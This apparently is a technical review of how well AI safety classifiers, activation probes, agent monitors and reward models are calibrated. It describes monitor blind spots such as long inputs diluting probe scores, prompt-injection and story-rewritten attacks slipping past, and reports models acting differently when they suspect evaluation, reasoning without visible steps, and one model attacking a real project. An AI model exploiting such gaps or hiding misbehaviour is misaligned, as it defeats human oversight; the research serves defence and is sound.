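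Ignoring the other tokens can make a model look more confident than it is. If a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 9.9%, "safe" 0.1% and other tokens the remaining 90%, rescaling the two labels to add up to one turns 9.9% into 99%. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) therefore keeps the original probabilities as a check. The problem should be small for models that reliably answer with one of the two labels. In the tests in *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), the two probabilities typically added up to nearly one before rescaling.

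Rounding also creates false certainty. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format whose largest value below 1 is about 0.996. Software that stores probabilities in this format rounds everything above 0.998 to exactly 1. Storing the difference between the logits avoids this.

### Why the scores run to extremes

Developers usually train guards to minimize cross-entropy, also called the log score. This loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct label approaches one, but it never reaches zero. Once a guard labels all its training examples correctly, multiplying every logit gap by the same factor greater than one lowers the loss further without changing any verdict.

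Suppose a guard assigns 99% confidence to its classification of every message. It classifies all its training examples and 99% of new messages correctly, so it is calibrated on new messages. Doubling the logit gaps raises its confidence to 99.99%. This lowers the training loss from 0.010 to 0.0001 but raises the loss on new messages from 0.056 to 0.092. Training therefore favors the change, even though the error rate implied by the guard's confidence is now 0.01%, a hundred times lower than the actual 1%. Ambiguous or mislabeled training examples discourage this overconfidence, unless the model is large enough to memorize them.

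A guard can also reduce its training loss by relying on any feature that separates the two classes, including a suspicious phrase. Lek and colleagues tested for this on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and similar prompts that are unsafe. They revealed each prompt from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recorded the probability of "unsafe" at each step. With existing guards, that probability often jumped from low to nearly 1 when a fragment such as "credit card details" appeared. Moving that phrase within the sentence could reverse the verdict.

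Liu and colleagues ran a simpler test, replacing the whole prompt with a space and then with the single word "unsafe". The probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2% for Llama-Guard, an early guard from Meta, and from 99.5% to 92.0% for WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI. Both drops are between 2.6 and 2.9 in log-odds, so WildGuard still classified the input as safe only because it started further from the threshold.

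Lek and colleagues tested guard models on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing trigger words typical of prompt-injection attacks. The false-alarm rate of a Granite Guardian model rose from 1.8% on prompts with one trigger word to 10.6% on prompts with three. Most guards made these mistakes with moderate confidence, but WildGuard made one with 99.44% confidence.

A guard model's verdict on a response can also depend on the prompt. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe responses with safe and unsafe prompts, 250 pairs in all. When the prompt was unsafe, the share of responses that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points. The increase was 31 points for WildGuard and close to zero for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate templates for judging prompts and responses.

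Guard models also face jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Attackers often reword a jailbreak until it works, and the resulting text may be unlike anything in the guard's training data. For such text, the guard's training provides no basis for its confidence scores, so scores that were calibrated on ordinary requests no longer indicate the error rate.

### Guards that reason before the verdict

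Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to classify text with and without this step. Reasoning improved accuracy, but most scores were below 10% or above 90%, even when the model was wrong. More scores fell between 30% and 70% when the model didn't reason first.

To see where the confidence came from, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message, this probability climbed from 9% to 99% over the course of the reasoning, and on average it rose steadily across false alarms. This is probably because the final token mostly restates the conclusion of the written argument. Its probability would then measure how well the verdict matches the argument, so it could be high even when the argument is bad.

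The loss of intermediate scores makes strict thresholds much less useful. When Chegini and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless text, the fine-tuned model caught 40.0% of harmful text when it did not reason and 13.8% when it did.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found an even more extreme case in GuardReasoner-VL, a guard for text and images that put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When Na had the guard write its reasoning several times for the same input, two runs gave opposite verdicts on 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases.

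The disagreements show, without any labels, that the guard's near-certainty is wrong. Two opposite verdicts can't both be correct, so the error rate must be at least half the disagreement rate. That minimum is 1.25% for text and 3.9% for images. Even the text figure is more than ten times the 0.1% error rate implied by 99.9% confidence. Na sampled the reasoning with some randomness, so verdicts may be more stable in normal use. But the real error rate is probably far higher than this minimum, because a guard can also make the same mistake every time.

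Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives a verdict in one pass without reasoning. Its scoring function limits the log-odds to between −10 and 10, so its confidence can't exceed 99.995%. Its ECE was 0.043, much better than that of most guards in other studies. Even so, 5.5% of the more confident half of its verdicts were wrong.

### The first broad audit

Liu and colleagues presented the first audit of many guards' calibration at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. They tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks. The table gives the results on all but one, which consisted of jailbreak attacks.

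| Guard | Average ECE, prompts | Range across prompt benchmarks | Average ECE, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.285 | 0.090 to 0.681 | 0.227 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 0.229 | 0.122 to 0.347 | 0.232 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.161 | 0.076 to 0.334 | 0.240 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.227 | 0.080 to 0.505 | 0.261 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.220 | 0.082 to 0.594 | 0.194 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.044 to 0.338 | 0.188 |
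| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 0.280 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 0.178 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 0.114 |

Even the best average ECEs, 0.144 for prompts and 0.114 for responses, are above the 0.10 that people typically regard as poor. A bigger problem for anyone relying on one of these guards is that its ECE can be low on one benchmark and very high on another. Liu and colleagues also plotted the distribution of confidence on one set of prompts, and most predictions by Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90%.

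Calibration also depended on which model wrote the answer. When WildGuard judged responses to jailbreaks, its ECE ranged from 0.092 for answers by Qwen to 0.373 for answers by Koala. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards generalize better when their training data include answers from many models.

WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 0.349 on the jailbreak prompts themselves. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, so WildGuard classified the prompts well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

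However, overconfidence can't explain most of this gap. An F1 of 92.8% means WildGuard mislabeled at most 13.4% of the prompts. Overconfidence can't add more than the error rate to ECE, because a guard that is 100% confident in every prediction overstates its accuracy by its error rate. If the paper calculated F1 and ECE from the same verdicts, at least 0.215 of the 0.349 must come from predictions that were right more often than their confidence implied. The attacks seem to have pushed many harmful prompts' scores toward 50% without changing the verdict. An operator who reviews uncertain cases would have had many prompts to check, but the result is not evidence that WildGuard's most confident verdicts were wrong.

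### General-purpose models as moderators

Many developers ask a general-purpose language model to moderate content instead of using a dedicated guard. Hu compared the two approaches on the same benchmark, Safety-Flag, which turns seven existing test sets into one task with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The general-purpose model chooses between option A, which flags the item, and option B, which doesn't. Its confidence comes from the logits of the two options, just as a guard's comes from the logits of "safe" and "unsafe".

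The earlier averages of 94% confidence and 74% accuracy cover six general-purpose models that differ widely. Hu also ranked each model's predictions by confidence and measured the error rate in the more confident half. The table combines these results. Hu doesn't give average confidence by model, but it equals accuracy plus ECE if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. The six sums average 94%, which matches the reported figure.

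| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Error rate in the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 99.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 99.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 99.0% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 94.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 90.4% | 33.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 80.5% | 24.7% |

The first row comes close to a test of tail calibration. The more confident half of Gemma's predictions must have an average confidence of at least 99.5%, so a calibrated model would make no more than about 3 or 4 errors in roughly 700 items, but Hu counted about 59. Wrong labels explain some of the difference, since the models used to check the labels gave a different label for about 6% of the items. Wrong labels could account for most of the errors in the more confident half of Qwen2.5-32B's predictions, but not for Llama-3.1-8B's 33% error rate.

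Llama flagged almost everything, including 85% of harmless items. Its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. The low ECE on harmful items is not evidence of good calibration, because a model that always flags with high confidence will look calibrated on items that deserve flagging. An operator also can't use that figure without knowing which items are harmful. On real traffic, which is mostly harmless, Llama's overall ECE would be close to 0.73.

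OLMo had the opposite bias and missed 54% of harmful items. Its ECE was 0.310 on harmful items but 0.063 on harmless ones. It would therefore appear well calibrated on mostly harmless traffic while letting through more than half of the harmful content.

Some of these biases come from how the prompt is written. When Hu swapped the letters for the two options, Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest dropped from 97% to 33%. A calibration result for a prompted model therefore applies only to the prompt that produced it.

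The four dedicated guards were better calibrated, with ECEs from 0.076 for Aegis to 0.178 for ShieldGemma. The general-purpose models averaged 0.205 on the same items. The guards also raised fewer false alarms, but ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed about a third. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of the items it missed fall outside that policy.

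### Scoring the text under each label

Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, which uses a masked diffusion model, a type of language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage. LLaDA-Guard assumes each label in turn and measures how well that label explains the text, whereas other guards read the text and predict a label.

To judge a prompt, the guard hides a random 15% of its tokens and calculates how probable the hidden tokens are if the prompt is unsafe, and then if it is safe. It repeats this with three random selections and scales the result up to the length of the prompt. The score is

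s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

If the two labels are equally common, s is the log-odds that the text is unsafe. To score an answer, the guard hides tokens only in the answer. A single phrase should have less influence because every part of the text contributes to the score. In the test that revealed prompts step by step, LLaDA-Guard's probability did rise more gradually than those of the other guards.

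This method can produce extreme scores because small differences add up over a long text. An average difference of 0.05 per token gives log-odds of 10 after 200 tokens, which is a probability of 99.995%. Scaling up from a small sample also magnifies random errors. Lek and colleagues found that using more than one random selection consistently improved calibration, which suggests that these errors make calibration worse.

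LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of the thirteen guards in their comparison. The table shows six of them.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |

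LLaDA-Guard leads Qwen3Guard by a wide margin but Llama Guard 3 by only a small one. It had the lowest ECE on just one of the seven test sets, and its average was lowest because none of its results were very bad. It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new scoring method, because Lek and colleagues reported no calibration scores for the same model with ordinary label prediction. They did find that this version classified less well.

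*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the ranking. It reports an average ECE of 0.055 for the smallest Qwen3Guard model on four of the same benchmarks. Lek and colleagues found 0.166 for that model on those benchmarks, and 0.097 for LLaDA-Guard. They ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which counts borderline content as unsafe, and the two teams may have selected different examples. Differences this large mean that an ECE describes a guard together with its settings and test data, so rankings from a single study deserve caution.

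Pham and colleagues focused mainly on formats missing from the guards' training data, such as logs of an AI agent's actions or rules written by a particular customer. Every public guard they tested had an ECE above 0.30 on at least one such format. The small Qwen3Guard, which was well calibrated on ordinary prompts and answers, had an ECE of 0.49 on agent logs. PolicyGuard, which specializes in policy violations, had an ECE of 0.15 and 0.08 on two policy benchmarks but 0.45 on the agent logs. Pham and colleagues reduced the ECE to between 0.06 and 0.10 on all three benchmarks by training a guard on several versions of each case, with a penalty for overconfidence.

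### What the overconfident error rate leaves out

Lek and colleagues also compared guards by their overconfident error rate, the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with confidence above 90%. LLaDA-Guard had one of the lowest rates, and Qwen3Guard's was substantially higher. They plot the individual rates but don't give the numbers.

The overconfident error rate alone can't show whether a guard is overconfident, because it doesn't account for how many predictions have confidence above 90%. Suppose a guard's rate is 5% and 80% of its predictions are in that range. Then 5/80, or 6.25%, of those predictions are wrong. If their average confidence is 93.75%, the guard is calibrated on average in that range, but if it is 99%, the guard makes more than six times as many errors as that confidence implies.

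The rate can also rank two guards in the wrong order. Suppose a second guard has an overconfident error rate of 3%, lower than the first guard's, but only 20% of its predictions are above 90% confidence. Then 15% of those confident predictions are wrong, and its high confidence is much less trustworthy than the first guard's. LLaDA-Guard's rate may be low partly because it makes fewer confident predictions.

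The missing number is the error rate among confident predictions alone. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) reports it for a model that answers multiple-choice questions, not a guard. When the model was at least 90% confident, it got 3.9% of 848 answers wrong on a test of hazardous biology knowledge, 7.5% of 550 on a similar test for cybersecurity, and 8 of 21 on questions about scientific papers. Guard developers could report the same figures, with separate rows for 99% and 99.9% confidence.

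### Evidence at 99% and above

None of the guard audits above counts errors separately at 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% confidence. Llama Guard 4's scores still show that it made extremely confident mistakes. Its ECE is almost the same as NemoGuard's, but its log score is more than three times as high.

The Brier score is an average of squared errors, and a mistake made with near-total confidence has a squared error of almost 1, so Llama Guard 4's Brier score of 0.127 leaves room for such mistakes on at most about 13% of examples. To produce its log score of 1.69, these mistakes would need an average log penalty of about 13. The penalty for a mistake at 99.9% confidence is only 6.9. Even after allowing for the penalties on less confident predictions, Llama Guard 4 could get both scores only if it was sometimes wrong with more than 99.999% confidence. The scores don't show how often this happened,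 and some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. The same calculation doesn't prove that any of the other guards made a mistake with more than 99% confidence.

*Parallax* (2026) tested a security system for AI agents that included a classifier for prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. When the classifier checked every type of action, it wrongly labeled 14 of 50 legitimate actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, as injections with a confidence of 1.00. Its training data contained the text of attacks but no agent actions. By default, the system skips the classifier for the types of action that cause these errors.

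These results show that near-certainty is unjustified in particular settings, but not how often a typical guard is wrong when it gives ordinary traffic a 99.9% probability of being safe. Most benchmarks are too small to measure that error rate.

### Deployed classifiers and hidden probabilities

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that the latest version of the classifier system protecting Anthropic's Claude models refuses 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. In more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, no jailbreak got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

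The refusal rate counts correct blocks and false alarms together, so it shows that false alarms affect at most 1 request in 2,000 but not how many blocks are correct. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, only a fifth of its refusals would be justified. The attack results are evidence about misses, but they measure the effort needed to break the system, not the probability of error. Neither measure describes a single classifier's scores, because the system uses more than one. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that a first stage that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

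Outside researchers can't check the calibration of token probabilities that a company doesn't release. Pham and colleagues give F1 scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 but no ECE, because the companies' interfaces didn't provide the probabilities. Hu also couldn't report ECE for GPT-5.4-mini. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation services because those services' scores have no simple interpretation as probabilities.

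Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence instead. Hu did this with a scale from 1 to 10 and found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for all six general-purpose models. But this scale has no value between 90% and 100%, so it can't distinguish 99% from 99.9%. Chegini and colleagues found that stated confidence often failed at strict thresholds. On several datasets, it caught no harmful cases when false alarms were limited to 1%.

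Asking the same question repeatedly is no better for this purpose. Hu collected five answers per item and found that agreement among them was worse than token probabilities at identifying mistakes. Five identical answers are also weak evidence of consistency, since a model that gives the opposite answer 45% of the time would still give its more common answer five times in a row about one time in twenty. Showing that a model gives the same verdict 99.9% of the time would take thousands of answers for a single message, and the model could still be wrong every time.

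## Monitors that watch a model's activations, reasoning or actions

Most monitors are either activation probes or language models prompted to judge how suspicious something looks. Researchers usually measure how many cases a monitor catches at a given false-alarm rate, which is only indirect evidence about whether its near-certain scores are right.

### What a monitor's score is

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the activations. The simplest probe multiplies a token's activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for that token. It then averages the scores over all tokens and adds a constant. The logistic function turns the total, z, into a probability:

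P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here, z is the log-odds of harm. Developers train probes with the same loss as guards, and this loss can push probe scores to extremes for the same reasons. Probes take very little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes the other common monitor, a language model that reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Developers can get a probability from such a model in much the same way as from a guard, but they often ask it for a rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 instead. A rating isn't a probability, so to turn a 10 into one, someone has to measure what fraction of the cases rated 10 are harmful.

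Even then, everything rated 10 gets the same probability. If half of those cases have a 99.9% chance of being harmful and the other half 90%, the operator can only say that a case rated 10 has about a 95% chance. Coarse ratings also limit the choice of threshold. If 2% of harmless cases get a 10, the operator must either accept a false-alarm rate of at least 2% or turn the alarm off.

Published results may be even coarser. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated audit scenarios as tests. A judge rated each transcript from 1 to 10, and Anthropic reported that 43% were rated 6 or higher, a figure that counts a 6 the same as a 10.

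### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes used activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and were trained on conversations written by GPT-4o. The best type overall was the attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Its mean AUROC was above 0.95 on development sets that differed substantially from its training data, and it needed about a millionth of the compute of comparable language-model monitors. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model.

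The probe's probabilities were also unreliable. McKenzie and colleagues built a two-stage system in which the probe scores every conversation and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. With a calibrated probe, the most uncertain conversations would be those scored near 50%. The researchers instead passed on the conversations closest to the median score, citing "imperfect probe calibration".

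This workaround suits their test sets, where half of the conversations are high-stakes. If only 1 in 100 were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary conversations, and the language model would mostly receive conversations that were clearly not high-stakes. Using the median also doesn't correct scores at the extremes.

The test sets were probably easier than real traffic. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped conversations rated 4 to 7 and those where GPT-4o reported low confidence. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the ambiguous conversations, where a probe is most likely to be confidently wrong.

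Probes can learn from very few examples. Further training on 32 conversations from the target setting, half of them high-stakes, improved performance. This is useful when harmful cases are rare, but a test with only 16 such cases can't measure the miss rate precisely. A probe that caught all 16 could still have a miss rate of 17%.

### Probes for Gemini and the problem of long inputs

Google has deployed probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which aimed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens take up too much memory. They then tested the probes on long prompts that combined a harmful request with several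 code repositories.

| Probe | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (20-head version) | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
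| Highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

The linear probe averages scores across tokens, which explains why it missed almost every long attack. If each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 7 in log-odds, the request scores 99.9% harmful on its own. If the request is placed among 899,900 tokens of ordinary code that score −7 each, the average is −6.998, and the prompt scores 99.9% safe. Real token scores vary much more than this, but averaging can still give a prompt a near-certain safe score when the harmful request in it would get a near-certain harmful score on its own.

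Using the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution but can cause false alarms on long prompts, which have more chances to contain a high-scoring token. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. This effect probably explains much of the 82% in the table.

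Kramár and colleagues chose the probe in the last row for further experiments. It calculates a weighted average for each run of ten tokens and takes the highest. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The chosen probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. A low score from this probe is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for some kinds of prompt than for others.

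Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies a case by itself when its score is very low or very high, and Flash classifies the cases in between. When about 8% of cases went to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. The other 92% are never sent to Flash, which saves compute but means Flash can't correct the probe's most confident mistakes. If a probe scored long attacks as 99.9% safe, as in the example above, none of them would reach Flash.

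### How false alarms add up over a task

Agents that take many steps also give a monitor many chances for a false alarm. If a harmless task contains n scored steps, each with an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1−p)^n. In Gao's example, a 5% rate per step becomes 40.1% over ten steps and 64.2% over twenty. The table extends the calculation to lower rates.

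| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. If a false alarm on one step always comes with false alarms on the other nine, the rate for the task stays at 5%. If no task has more than one false alarm, the rate is 50%. Gao points out that the rate per step can't show where in this range a monitor falls, however many steps the tester scores. The solution is to set the threshold using the highest score from each harmless task.

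### Gao's audit of alarm thresholds

Gao applied this approach to monitors for four different targets:

- **High-stakes inputs.** The monitor predicts whether a prompt is high-stakes, using data from McKenzie and colleagues.
- **Refusals.** The monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request.
- **AgentDojo.** In this benchmark, an agent reads tool results that contain hidden instructions from an attacker. The monitor predicts whether the agent, a small Qwen model, will carry them out.
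- **ST-WebAgentBench.** An agent works in a web application for managing customer records, and the monitor predicts whether it will fail at its task.

Gao set the threshold at one of the highest scores from a set of independent harmless cases. With 100 cases, the second-highest score keeps the false-alarm rate below 4.7% and the fifth-highest keeps it below 8.9%, both with 95% confidence. Gao used these thresholds for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on AgentDojo.

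Gao then tested the thresholds on new cases. "Combined" monitors in the table use both activations and the visible text.

| Target and monitor | AUROC | Caught at 5% budget | Actual false alarms | Caught at 10% budget | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, combined | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
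| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, last token's activations | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, average activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

None of the monitors met Gao's requirement of catching at least 80% of positive cases at both budgets. They failed for such different reasons that no single remedy would fix them all.

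**Gao had too few harmless cases to set a threshold for ST-WebAgentBench.** By the zero-failure bound, a 5% false-alarm budget needs at least 59 independent harmless cases and a 10% budget needs 29, but Gao had only 23. The test runs contained 2,237 scored steps, but steps from the same task template don't count as independent cases. Without a threshold, the monitor never raised an alarm, so its false-alarm rate of zero is uninformative.

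A small set of cases can also make the threshold stricter than necessary. Gao had 69 harmless cases for the high-stakes monitor, so the threshold for the 5% limit on false alarms had to be the highest score among them. The actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%, and a lower threshold would have caught more.

Ratings from 1 to 10 would make this worse. Gao's method raises an alarm only if a score is strictly above the threshold, so that the guarantee holds even when scores are tied. Suppose a language-model monitor gives 1% of harmless tasks a rating of 10. With 59 calibration tasks, there is a 45% chance that at least one gets a 10. The threshold for the 5% budget would then be 10, and the monitor would never raise an alarm because no rating can exceed 10.

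A monitor with a valid threshold is still of little use if harmful cases don't score above it. The AgentDojo monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the attacker's instructions. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as high as 7.6%, which would still be poor.

However, the contrast between 0.922 and zero arises partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, whereas each of the 38 cases consists of ten attempts at the same task. Ten attempts give a harmless case more chances to score high, which raises the threshold. When Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case, a monitor that read only the text caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% budget, compared with 2 of 38 when each case had ten attempts. An operator who never retries a task shouldn't expect the results in the table.

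AUROC can also fall when a monitor gets better at detection within a false-alarm limit. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to focus on separating cases at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt for a 5% limit made detection much worse.

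**Poor transfer to new cases.** On AgentDojo, two monitors had thresholds meant to keep false alarms to at most 10%, but they raised false alarms in 14 and 15 of 75 cases (18.7% and 20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The two sets had different user tasks but came from the same benchmark and used the same agent, so the change from a benchmark to real users could easily be larger.

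False alarms can also be concentrated in certain kinds of cases, which an overall rate does not show. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of AgentDojo cases overall but in 14% of those involving the messaging app Slack.

Collecting more harmless cases helps set a threshold, but it doesn't make harmful cases score higher or make new tasks resemble old ones. At the 5% budget, adding activations to the text raised detection of high-stakes inputs from 38% to 64%, and Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors are useless. The AgentDojo evidence is limited because it covers one small model and one type of attack, with fewer unsafe cases than the minimum of 40 Gao had planned for.

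### From staged tests to real use

Researchers usually test monitors on attacks they wrote themselves or on situations designed to elicit misbehavior. If models behave differently when a situation seems to be a test, misbehavior may be more common in real use and look different to the monitor, so scores calibrated on the tests may not stay calibrated.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the findings. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told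 about a monitor.

A model may consider that it is being tested without acting differently because of it, and cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this effect on behavior for Mythos 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect in an environment where models were known to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for Fable 5.1, the previous version, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and few real tests include such a plain label.

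A change of this size could still make a monitor's scores overconfident. Suppose a monitor is calibrated on tests where 7% of runs involve cheating, and the rate in real use is 34%. The odds of cheating are then 6.8 times as high, so a run scored as 99.9% likely to be honest is only about 99.3% likely to be. Among runs with that score, nearly seven times as many would involve cheating as the score implies, even if cheating looked the same in both settings.

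Misbehavior may look different in a newer model, especially to a monitor that reads written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. If a model can plan more without writing it down, the absence of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. A monitor calibrated on an older model that wrote out more of its reasoning would then be overconfident in its safe scores, though its scores for openly suspicious reasoning might still be right. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

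Models can also wrongly conclude that a real situation is a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by real people outside the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. They also warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that accepted them might give a low suspicion score to an attack on real people.

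Operators can check false alarms directly on real traffic, which is plentiful and mostly harmless. They can set a threshold on recent traffic and reset it whenever the model or its users change. Misses are much harder to check because real misbehavior is rare and often unlabeled. Developers therefore still depend mainly on staged cases to check claims that a run is 99.9% safe. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

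## Reward models and the selection of top-scoring answers

Developers use a reward model's scores to pick the highest-scoring of several answers or to train a model to write answers that score higher, rather than comparing the scores with a threshold. Both methods favor the highest-scoring answers, including those that score high by mistake.

### From two scores to a probability

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of their matches. It converts the scores of two answers to the same prompt into the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

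P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic function of the score gap, so the gap is the log-odds that people prefer A. A gap of 4.6 means a 99% probability, and a gap of 6.9 means 99.9%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training on this formula encourages the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. The loss is again the log score, so it can enlarge the gaps for the same reasons that it enlarges a guard's logits. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that going through its preference data more than once drastically raised the models' loss on held-out pairs.

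A reward model's score for a single answer is not a probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The higher-scoring of two answers has a 99.9% predicted chance of being preferred whether they score 12 and 5 or −88 and −95. On RewardBench, a standard test of paired chosen and rejected answers, the scores of Wang and colleagues' best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore advises calibrating reward scores before using them for tasks such as safety gating.

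Tail calibration for a reward model depends on pairs of answers whose scores differ by 4.6 or more. The model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer in at least 99% of these pairs, and checking calibration means comparing that prediction with how often they do. There is only one tail to check, because a 99.9% chance that people prefer A is the same as a 0.1% chance that they prefer B.

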